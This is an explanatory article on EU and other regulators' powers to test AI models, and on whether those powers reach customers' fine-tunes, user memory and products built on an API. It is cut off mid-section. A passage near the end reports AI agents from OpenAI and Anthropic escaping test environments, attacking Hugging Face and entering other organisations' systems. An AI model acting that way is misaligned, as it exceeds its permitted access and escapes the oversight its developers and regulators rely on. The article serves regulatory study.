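# Regulators' legal powers to evaluate AI models, and whether they reach versions adapted to a customer or user

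## What an evaluation power is, and how models in use come to differ from the model released

An evaluation power is a legal power to obtain access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or to a product built on one, and to test it. Several governments have adopted or proposed such powers in recent years, mostly for large general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can write, program and answer questions in many fields. The older and more familiar information power lets a regulator demand documents, data or answers from a company, but does not give it access to the model. The difference is like that between a food inspector asking for a kitchen's temperature log and measuring the temperature of the food directly.

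An information power lets a regulator obtain what a company already knows or can be ordered to find out. Usually that means the company's own test results, on the versions it chose to test. An evaluation power can produce evidence that nobody had before, but it is a poor way to learn what the company knew and when, so a regulator may well want both. Some laws require a developer to hire an outside auditor, but if the regulator receives only the auditor's report, this is still an information power, however thorough the audit.

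Either power has to apply to some version of a model, and it can be unclear which version that is. A developer's release tests mostly cover the base model, meaning the model as released, before any customer or user has changed how it behaves. Much of what people use is an adapted instance, a version whose behaviour differs from the base model's because of fine-tuning, stored memory, or added instructions and tools. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning a language model to a user's task or preferred style can compromise its safety, though the conclusion can change with the benchmark and the evaluator. In tests with *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark that scores prompt adherence and perceptual quality alongside safety, harmful output returned after ordinary fine-tuning while quality held steady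 or improved.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no clear, consistent definition of "model" or "system". They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. On that definition, adding a memory store changes the system but not the model, while retraining changes the model. The distinction matters legally because the EU's AI Act attaches different duties to models and to systems.

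### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, whose values are set during training. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples. A hosted fine-tune is a version that is trained on examples a customer supplies and stays on the developer's servers.

Google's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023) describes one design, adapter tuning. Google's training service loads the base model and some hundreds of prompt-and-response examples from the customer. Training keeps the model's weights frozen and adjusts only a small added set of numbers, the adapter, which Google saves in a storage area set aside for that customer. When a request comes in, Google fetches the adapter and sends it, along with the customer's prompt, to a shared copy of the base model. The shared copy applies the adapter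 for that one request and keeps neither the adapter nor the prompt.

So the customer's "own model" is a small file, and the complete adapted model exists only while a request is running. A regulator who asked Google for a copy would be asking for both the base model and the adapter, which are kept in different places. The paper describes the design as of July 2023, but Google Cloud still refers readers to it in its guide to tuning Gemini. The guide also covers full fine-tuning, which updates every weight and costs more to train and to run. Adapters are among the parts that Sun and colleagues had to classify one by one as model or system. They are hard to classify because they consist of trained parameters but leave the base model's file unchanged.

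The host stores the adapted model's file, but the customer has nearly all the rights over it. Google gives customers sole use of their adapters and lets them delete an adapter at any time. Its own staff need a business justification to enter the customer's area, and Google logs each entry. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, likewise promises business customers sole use of their custom models. On one of its hosting services, Microsoft does not let the customer download the fine-tuned model, but the customer may delete it and nobody else may use it.

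The company that hosts a model may also not be the one that developed it. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own cloud, with no connection to OpenAI's services, and does not make customers' prompts or training data available to OpenAI. Microsoft also checks fine-tuned models for harmful responses before customers deploy them, but logs only whether each model is deployable. A regulator who used an information power to request the safety record of one customer's fine-tuned model might get little more than that result.

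Example B is a model fine-tuned for an insurer and hosted on the developer's servers. The insurer supplied a few hundred past claims, each with the letter its staff sent in reply, and the developer's service used them to train a version that drafts such letters. Only the insurer's staff use it.

Arrangements like this have become harder to set up at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and active customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tunes keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. Several older ones, including those built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, will shut down on 23 October 2026, after which a regulator would have no running version to test. Google still offers self-serve fine-tuning for Gemini, so example B remains an ordinary case.

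### Memory

A language model by itself carries nothing over from one request to the next. Microsoft describes the models it hosts as stateless, meaning that they do not store prompts or replies. A product that appears to remember its user stores text outside the model and adds the relevant parts to the model's input. The memory state is this store of notes, past conversations and settings for one user.

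OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists what can make up ChatGPT's memory state, depending on plan and region: past chats, saved memories, the user's custom instructions, files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI stores saved memories separately from the chat history, so deleting a chat may leave behind a memory that came from it. The newer version of the feature continually updates a summary of the user's context, but the summary leaves things out. OpenAI also warns that the sources listed under a reply may not show every factor that shaped the reply.

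Anthropic's assistant, Claude, saves encrypted memory entries by topic, and the user can read, edit or delete each one, according to the company's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. By default, Claude leaves out subjects such as health, religion and politics, but the user can choose to include them. Users can also export their memory to another company's assistant or import it from one, though Anthropic calls that feature experimental.

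In both products the company holds the data and the user decides what to keep, though on a workplace account the employer also has a say. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that ordinary chats remain in the account until the user deletes them or a workplace policy removes them. OpenAI then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. Anthropic lets the owner of a team or enterprise account decide whether memory is available. The owner cannot view members' entries but can erase them all by switching the feature off.

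Example A is a consumer assistant, run by the model's developer, that has built up a year of memory about one user. She has used it most days to plan meals, draft difficult emails to her brother and think about leaving her job. The developer holds the model, the chats and the memory, and neither the chats nor the memory has changed the model's weights.

### Another company's instructions and tools

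Companies also build products on a model without training it. Their software calls the model over an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Each request can include the company's standing instructions, the user's question, any notes or documents the software has looked up, and a list of tools the model may use, such as a web search or a customer database.

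These additions can change a model's behaviour enough to affect the outcome of a criminal case. Sun and colleagues cite the case of AlienChat, a Chinese application. A court convicted its developers of producing obscene material, and blamed them rather than the underlying model because the components they had added elicited the output.

A model's developer sees only what passes through its API. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs, which may contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days to detect abuse, or longer if the law requires it. What else it stores depends on which part of the API the customer uses. The basic chat function stores almost nothing, a newer one keeps responses for 30 days by default, and a third keeps whole conversations until the customer deletes them. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs. If a customer's product sends data to an outside tool,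 the tool's operator sets the retention rules for that data.

The instructions are also moving out of the developer's reach. OpenAI let companies save reusable prompts on its platform, but it plans to shut that feature down on 30 November 2026 and tells customers to put the text into their own code. A company's documents may never have been on the platform. When a customer connects its own data to an OpenAI model on Azure, Microsoft leaves the data in the store the customer chose, without copying it, and fetches the relevant passages for each request.

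Example C is another company's product that calls the model over an API and keeps its own memory store, such as a budgeting assistant sold by a small firm. The firm has written the instructions, connected the assistant to its customers' bank balances, and built a database of notes on each customer's debts and habits. Only the firm has the whole product, while the model's developer may have nothing, or a few weeks of logged requests that contain some of those notes.

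### Five questions for any such law

A regulator's reach over these three products depends on the wording of the power. Five questions bring most of it out.

1. What object does the law name? It may be a model, a product, or a model above some threshold of training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training it. A law about models above a threshold plainly covers the base model under example B. Whether the insurer's version counts as that same model, as a new one or as neither is a matter of definition.

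2. Who must comply? In example A the answer hardly matters, because one company has everything. In example C an order to the developer misses the memory store. If the insurer in example B had bought its fine-tune through Microsoft, an order addressed to OpenAI would reach a company that has never seen the training data.

3. What triggers the power? A regulator may be free to act at any time, or may have to wait for an incident, a suspected breach, or a set of documents that fails to settle the matter. The trigger often carries a purpose with it. A regulator with power to investigate catastrophic risk may have no business asking how a budgeting assistant treats people in debt.

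4. What access does the law grant? Reading documents is the least of it. Beyond that a regulator might send prompts to the model as a customer does, send them with the developer's safety filters switched off, or inspect the weights. Access to the base model through an ordinary account includes nobody's adapter and nobody's memory.

5. What penalty backs the power? Without a fine, a ban or a court order behind it, a "power" to test is an agreement that the company can leave.

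### Three degrees of reach

The narrowest evaluation power covers only the base model. If examples A, B and C all use the same base model, the evaluator would run the same test for each and get the same result. The test would not cover the year of notes, the claims letters or the link to the bank balances.

A power can reach further, to a test-built instance, which is an adapted instance that an evaluator creates for testing without any real user's data. For example A this looks fairly easy. The evaluator opens an account and invents a person with a year of history, and an import feature like Anthropic's might shorten the work. For example C the evaluator could sign up as a customer of the budgeting firm, or ask the firm for its instructions and tools and rebuild the product. The second route requires a power over the firm.

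Example B is harder because the evaluator needs to use the developer's fine-tuning service and a plausible set of invented claims, and even then the copy may not behave like the original. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained nine language models to detect made-up answers, using four sizes of training set for each. They repeated each of the 36 set-ups 59 times, changing only the random seed. In one set-up, most runs scored about 0.97 for accuracy, but roughly one in five fell below the required level and several did little better than chance. The tests measured task performance, not safety, on models far smaller than today's leading ones, but they still give evaluators reason not to treat a rebuilt fine-tune as a stand-in for the insurer's. Choi and colleagues point out that the party that ran the training sees every run, while the customer sees one model. An information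 power over the developer's training records would therefore help an evaluator judge how far to trust a rebuilt copy.

The most far-reaching evaluation power would let a regulator demand a live instance, meaning an adapted instance that exists for a real customer or user and contains that person's data. The practical difficulty varies a good deal. A regulator could in principle test the insurer's fine-tune by sending it invented claims, without anyone opening the training letters, although models sometimes repeat their training examples. In example A, the regulator would be testing the memory itself, so it could not test this user's assistant without using her year of conversations. The assistant may also keep changing, since her next chat may alter the summary. In example C, the regulator would need the budgeting firm's database, which holds the finances of people who have perhaps never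 heard of the model's developer. Such demands are subject to privacy law and, in the United States, to constitutional limits on searches.

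## The EU's power to evaluate general-purpose models

The European Union (EU) adopted its AI Act in 2024 as a regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of these models, meaning the companies that develop them and place them on the EU market under their own names.

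Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm note *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For models already on the market before August 2025, the trade news site PPC Land (2026) gives August 2027 as the start of full enforcement. This delay could matter in example B, the insurer's hosted fine-tune. If the insurer built on one of these older models, the developer may retire that model, and the fine-tune with it, before the AI Office can act.

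### From a first conversation to a fine

Much of the AI Office's contact with companies involves no formal power. The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice". In these, Commission staff and a provider discuss how the company assesses and reduces risk. The Act also provides for a formal version, the structured dialogue. Before asking for access to a model, the AI Office may invite the provider to explain its internal testing and its safeguards against systemic risk, which is large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 92* leaves this step to the AI Office's discretion, so a company cannot insist on it.

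Under Article 91, the Commission may demand the documents that providers must keep under the Act, and any further information it needs to judge whether they meet Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 sets the duties of every provider, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. Article 55 adds testing, risk reduction and incident reporting for models with systemic risk. As a lawyers' guide on Mondaq explains, the Commission must give the legal basis and purpose of each request, set a deadline and warn of fines. A company that builds on someone else's model can also complain to the AI Office about that model's provider, and a well-supported complaint may lead to a request. The budgeting firm in example C could complain about the developer whose model it calls.

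The Commission can use a request under Article 91 to get evidence about adapted instances without testing them itself. If the developer in example A has measured how a year of memory changes its assistant's behaviour, the results may be relevant to its Article 55 duties, and the Commission could ask for them. The budgeting firm would not have to answer such a request about its own product, because it does not provide a general-purpose model.

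Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model on either of two grounds. The first is to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second, which applies only to models with systemic risk, is to investigate that risk at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The second ground does not require an earlier request for information. In both cases the AI Office must first consult the Board, on which each member state has a representative, but it does not need the Board's consent.

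The legal ground for an evaluation affects how much an adapted instance matters. A model that drafts claims letters for one insurer is very unlikely to create a systemic risk at EU level. But a flaw in how memory changes a very widely used assistant might create one, and the AI Office could then have good reason to test the model with memory attached.

The Commission next adopts a decision requesting access. The decision must state the purpose and reasons, set a time limit and mention the fines for refusal. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests. It must check the experts' ownership, staff and resources, and their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object to an expert who lacks independence.

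If the AI Office then finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets it require the provider to comply or to reduce the risk. In the most extreme case, it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Joel Christoph, a researcher on technology governance, compares this mechanism to settlements in EU competition law (Christoph (2026), *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The measures apply to the model, so they are poorly suited to fixing a problem in one adapted instance. Recalling the base model would stop all three example products.

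In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings, based on a prima facie finding of infringement. These can include keeping a model off the market.

Article 101 sets a single ceiling on fines, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mondaq's guide applies this ceiling to providers that ignore a request for information or refuse access to their model, and it appears to be right. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for those failures, 1% or €7.5 million, but these figures match Article 99(5), which concerns misleading answers to national authorities and to the bodies that certify products. A provider that refuses access therefore risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's main duties. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

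Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years from the conduct to decide on a fine. A request for access or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, not counting time in court.

### What the Commission may ask for

Article 92 provides for access through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a reference page from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

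Article 2 of the implementing regulation lists the kinds of access that a decision may require. The narrowest is access through an API. A decision may also require the source code and the weights, with which evaluators could run the model themselves, examine its internal workings and train it further. The list also includes access to the servers and software that run the model, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". A decision may require all levels of access that the provider gives its own employees, and the wording allows for other kinds of access too.

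The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. The Commission may set minimum speed and capacity, which would stop a provider from providing a connection too slow for a test of many thousands of prompts. It must specify the means, tools, components and conditions of access in its decision.

The Commission may also require the provider to disable any logging that could track its access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A company that could read the evaluators' prompts would learn what they were looking for. But to test the memory of a product like example A, an evaluator would have to let the company's system record some of the test conversations.

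The Commission published a draft of these rules on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. Comparing the draft, as PPC Land quoted it, with the final text shows how the access rules changed:

| Subject | March 2026 draft | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System state | "access to inspect and modify system state interaction with the model" | Access to inspect and modify "the system state during interaction with the model" |
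| Employee-level access | All levels of access granted to employees | The same, with the addition that access is "not limited to" those levels |
| Logging | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Provider may have to disable it |
| Reply to preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that the clause on employees made the standard depend on each provider's internal practice. It proposed "access necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives" instead. The Commission kept the clause and widened it, although the final text also requires access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. The association also complained that providers had no way to contest the terms of access before complying. The final text adds no such procedure, though providers can ask for more time. Providers can also challenge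 a Commission decision in the EU courts under general EU law, but a challenge does not by itself suspend the decision.

Other comments were more favorable. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the draft as a way to make the Act's powers usable and recommended seven improvements.

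### Two readings of "system state"

The draft's phrase about system state was ungrammatical and barely made sense. The final one is grammatical, but neither the Act nor the European Commission's implementing regulation defines the term. In computing, the state of a system is everything it holds at a given moment. While a language model answers a request, that includes at least its input text and the numbers it computes while producing its reply. An evaluator who could change these might, for example, alter the model's instructions and check whether it still refuses a dangerous request.

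On a narrow reading, Article 2 covers only that. On a wide reading, "system" means the whole product around the model, so its state includes stored notes, user settings and connected tools. The Commission's power would then extend to memory states, perhaps even those of real users.

The wording gives considerable support to the wide reading. System state is listed alongside weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, so it presumably covers something they don't. When a product retrieves notes about a user, those notes are in the model's input while it answers, so they are part of the state "during interaction" on either reading. The hosting infrastructure may also contain more than the base model. Google, for example, stores customers' adapters itself, and access equal to an employee's might extend to them. A provider that handed over the bare model but withheld the software through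 which most people use it would arguably be constraining the evaluation.

Comments by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, fit this reading. She told Reuters in October 2026 that the Act "covers the whole life cycle of these models" and pointed to companies' duty to keep monitoring them, according to Anews' *EU tech chief says bloc well equipped to fend off rogue AI* (2026). But she was defending the Act against the charge that it was already outdated, and a company's duty to monitor a model does not settle what the Commission may test itself.

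The first argument against the wide reading is that an implementing regulation fills in the details of the Act and cannot enlarge it. Whatever "system state" means, Article 2 of the regulation can grant only what Article 92 of the Act allows, which is access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". Article 2 also sets similar limits. The access must suit the evaluation's objectives, and paragraph 4 requires the provider to open up the elements of the model that are necessary to achieve them. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, a user's stored notes are not an element of the model.

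The Act also has a separate term, "AI system", for a working product built around one or more models, and the Commission did not use it in Article 2. Other provisions, including Article 75a, give the AI Office powers over some of these products. Those provisions would be partly redundant if Article 92 already covered every product that runs on a general-purpose model.

The narrow reading of what the Commission may evaluate is stronger because it follows from Article 92 itself. It still allows evaluators to test the model with notes, instructions and extra training, since people use these models that way. Evaluators can invent all three for the test, and it is still a test of the model. An instance built for testing is therefore a method of evaluation, and the ban on constraints helps evaluators who want to create one. A live instance usually provides evidence about what one customer or user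 has done with the model, rather than about the model itself. No EU court has yet ruled on any of this.

### The three products under each reading

The two readings differ less on test-built instances than on live ones:

| Product and instance | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| A: assistant with memory, test-built | Mostly | Yes |
| A: assistant with memory, live | No | Possibly, if the purpose requires it |
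| B: insurer's fine-tune, test-built | Yes | Yes |
| B: insurer's fine-tune, live | Only if it counts as the same model and is necessary | Probably, if the model's provider hosts it |
| C: budgeting assistant, test-built | An imitation only | An imitation only |
| C: budgeting assistant, live | No | Only what reaches the developer |

In example A, an evaluator can place a year of invented notes in the model's input, even through an API. But the narrow reading may leave out the developer's software for choosing and summarising what to remember, and an evaluator's notes could differ from what that software would have kept. On the wide reading, the Commission could ask for a test account that uses the real memory software.

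To use the user's own year of conversations, the Commission would have to explain, in the reasons for its request, why it needed her notes when invented ones were available. It probably could not do so in an ordinary evaluation. It would have a better argument after an incident in which assistants with long memories behaved dangerously in many accounts, if test accounts had failed to reproduce the problem. Data protection law would still apply.

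For example B, access to the weights would let evaluators train the model on invented claims even if the developer would not sell them fine-tuning. Choi and colleagues found that training runs vary, so one rebuilt copy would be weak evidence about the insurer's own version. That matters less if the question concerns the base model. The evaluators could run the training many times and measure how often it weakened the model's safeguards. That rate would describe the base model and be useful for every customer's fine-tune.

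Whether the insurer's actual adapter is part of "the general-purpose AI model concerned" depends mainly on a rule that treats a modified version as a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. An early European Commission question-and-answer page treated the stages of a model's development as a single model, but a customer's later training is not obviously one of those stages. The duty to give access falls on the model's provider, but another company may hold the adapter, depending on where it is hosted.

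Neither reading covers most of Example C. The budgeting firm is not a provider of a general-purpose model, and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model would not include the firm's own database. The wide reading would add access to, at most, the notes that pass through the developer's API or remain in its logs. Evaluators could imitate the firm's product, but without the firm's help they would have to guess its instructions and tools.

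### Requests for information since August 2026

The Commission took its first formal step, sending companies requests for information, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August. This is better supported than the 29 August date in Mondaq's guide, because Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model providers and was in a good position to see the letters. The later date also cannot be right, since Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received requests. It probably comes from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests over the weekend of 29 and 30 August, which is described in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des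 dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 others received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluation should work at the same time. Each request was titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq says a company need not answer simple requests about AI systems, though it calls requests for information in general legally binding. Article 91, which covers models, has no such exemption.

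According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the safety questions covered how companies used external experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release. The monitoring question is the closest the Commission has publicly come to asking about adapted instances. A developer that monitors its model in use can see the insurer's letters, the budgeting assistant's requests and its own users' conversations, or at least the warnings they trigger. Its answer might therefore describe behaviour that no test of the base model would find.

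However, a company can only report what it has noticed. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Bloomberg dates a first approach about the incidents to October. Virkkunen said the Commission lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. She acknowledged that it had learned of some cases from the press.

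These incidents also raised the question of whether the Act applies to a model before release. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. But Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce risks from the development of their models, as KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) notes. If the lawyers are right, a regulator might have to wait until release to test even the base model.

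By early December the Commission had announced no decision requesting access under Article 92. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January 2027. A Commission spokesperson responded that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not itself be an evaluation, and the Commission may evaluate a model without opening them.

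The Commission has still been preparing to run tests. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German site Heise, the Commission said in September 2026 that it was building its own secure test environments so that it could examine the most advanced models without relying only on the companies' accounts. It also said it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. A base model copied into such an environment would not include any customer's adapter or any user's memory, so evaluators who wanted either would have to build it there.

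### The talks over Claude Mythos

So far, the EU has gained access to advanced models by negotiation. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, but did not release it to the general public. The Commission wanted to understand the risks. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, by May the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without obtaining access, while OpenAI had offered access to its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. A Commission spokesperson would not say whether the Commission had asked for access to Mythos.

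In June Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. The two sides still had to settle the terms, including how much access Anthropic might have to European systems while the EU used the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic had also told Brussels it needed permission from the US government, which at the time generally opposed sharing the model with foreign governments.

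ENISA finally gained access to a later version, Mythos 5, and was testing it by 10 September, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

None of this was an evaluation under Article 92. For most of the talks the Commission had no power to compel access, and ENISA, not the AI Office, received access. In June, Virkkunen said that access to models would become mandatory, where necessary, from August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That prospect may have helped the negotiations, but Anthropic made its offer two months before the power existed, and nobody has reported that the Commission threatened to use it.

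Compelling access would not resolve objections from the US government either. If it again objected to sharing a model, an American provider facing a decision under Article 92 would have to risk either a fine in Europe or its own government's displeasure. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access, but it cannot examine a model held on American servers without someone's cooperation.

### Outside evaluators and embedded evaluation

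The AI Office has meanwhile worked on who should do the testing. It has few people for the job. According to the title of Agence Europe's report, 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. Christoph warned in May that the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models was even smaller.

In July 2026 the AI Office held a workshop with experts from 19 organisations on how to score external evaluators for qualifications and independence. The European Commission's report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, covers the evaluators that providers involve to meet their Article 55 duties, which the voluntary Code of Practice spells out. These evaluators are separate from the experts the Commission may appoint under Article 92. Providers decide what their evaluators can test, and the AI Office can request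 the results under Article 91.

A second workshop, planned for January 2027, will cover embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, defines this as giving qualified outsiders employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. This is much like the employee-level access in Article 2. The main difference is that embedded access lasts longer, so an evaluator who stays for months can follow a model through training, internal use and release.

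The call asks what embedded evaluators should be able to see, and suggests training data, models that the company uses only internally, internal deployment logs, monitoring systems and incident records. It also asks how the evaluators and the company should resolve disputes over scope, and on what grounds a company might delay or redact a report. Internal deployment logs record the company's own use of its models, including use by staff who have given them tools and standing instructions, so evaluators could see some live adapted instances. The call's list is described as open-ended, but it does not include customers' fine-tunes or users' memory.

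## When a fine-tuned model is still the same model in EU law

Whether the AI Office could use Article 92 to test the insurer's fine-tune in example B depends on how EU law classifies it. The fine-tune could be part of the developer's general-purpose model, a new model with the insurer as its provider, or only a component of a product that the insurer uses. The Act does not settle this, and the main guide is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025.

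### Models and systems in the Act

Article 3 of the Act defines AI systems and general-purpose AI models. An AI system is, in short, a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as content or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most AI agents, which pursue complex goals with little human supervision, meet this definition. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

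According to recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, models are essential components of AI systems but need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems.

The classification determines which regulator can act and what it can demand. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems under separate powers.

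The Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model", so it is unclear what counts as part of a model. This gap is common; Sun and colleagues collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model". Their own definition, based on trained parameters, helps to fill the gap, and the table uses it to test whether the parts that customers and products most often add belong to the model.

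| Added part | Trained parameters? | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning adapter | Yes | The model |
| Standing instructions | No | The system |
| Notes or documents fetched during use | No | The system |
| Filter on inputs or outputs | Sometimes | The model in some cases, otherwise the system |

Under this test, the insurer's adapter is part of the model because it adjusts the base model's parameters and cannot work alone. Sun and colleagues also assign training data to the model and data fetched during use to the system. The insurer's past claims letters would therefore fall under the model, and the budgeting firm's notes on its customers' debts under the system.

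Companies do not always use "model" this way. Many use it for a model sold together with safety filters and standing instructions. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has published "system cards" since GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Sun and colleagues argue that this packaging should not change a company's duties, because a product that contains a model still has a model provider.

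Their test does not show whose model the insurer's adapter belongs to, or whether adding it creates a new model. Companies have to look to the Commission's guidelines for that. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

### When the provider changes its own model

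The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities. It treats any later development by the provider, or by someone acting on its behalf, as part of the same model, whether before or after release. The Commission chose this approach because developers often derive one version from another, for example by merging the weights of several versions or storing weights at lower precision to reduce running costs. This makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

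The law firm Orrick compared the final guidelines with the consultation draft. According to its *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the final text clarifies that the original provider's fine-tuning never creates a new model, even when it specialises the model for a particular use.

If the developer in example B had trained a version for claims letters on its own initiative and sold it to several insurers, that version would legally be the same model as the original, even if it behaved very differently. The developer would have to update its documentation to cover the new version and, if the model posed systemic risk, include the version in its risk assessments. The AI Office could presumably demand access to the version under Article 92 as part of the model concerned.

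The Commission also applies the later deadline for older models, 2 August 2027, throughout a model's lifecycle. A developer that keeps improving an older model without a new pre-training run therefore appears to keep that deadline for each new version.

The rule also matters to the dispute over whether the Act applies before release. If a model's lifecycle starts with pre-training, some duties can begin then too. The Commission expects a provider to estimate its training compute before the run starts, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Lawyers who say that the Act covers only models on the market can reply that Article 3 excludes models still in development. The guidelines do not reconcile that exclusion with duties that begin during pre-training.

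### When a customer changes the model

According to recital 97, companies may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", but the Act does not specify how much change this takes. In the European Commission's view, a company that modifies a model someone else released (a downstream modifier) becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. The Commission says on its website that this happens "only in exceptional circumstances".

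Developers often keep the amount of compute they used secret. A customer that does not know the figure and cannot estimate it should instead use one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and one-third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not.

A modifier that crosses the threshold takes on a provider's duties, but mostly for its own changes. It must document those changes and the new training data it used, but not the whole model again. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and assess the systemic risks itself.

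Strictly, the one-third figure is only an indicator, so a company could become a provider with less compute if it changed the model enough. The Commission seems unlikely to apply the rule that way often. Its guidelines expressly allow exceptions to the compute figure for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, but the section on modifiers has no such passage, and the Commission's website presents the threshold as a plain rule.

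The Commission has said it will review the guidelines as technology and the market develop, but it does not appear to have revised the threshold since July 2025. The AI Office has also released answers to frequently asked questions, including some on models that another company fine-tunes, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, notes that it is still somewhat unclear in practice when a modifier becomes a provider.

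### How far below the threshold ordinary fine-tuning falls

The European Commission gives a formula for estimating the training compute of large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

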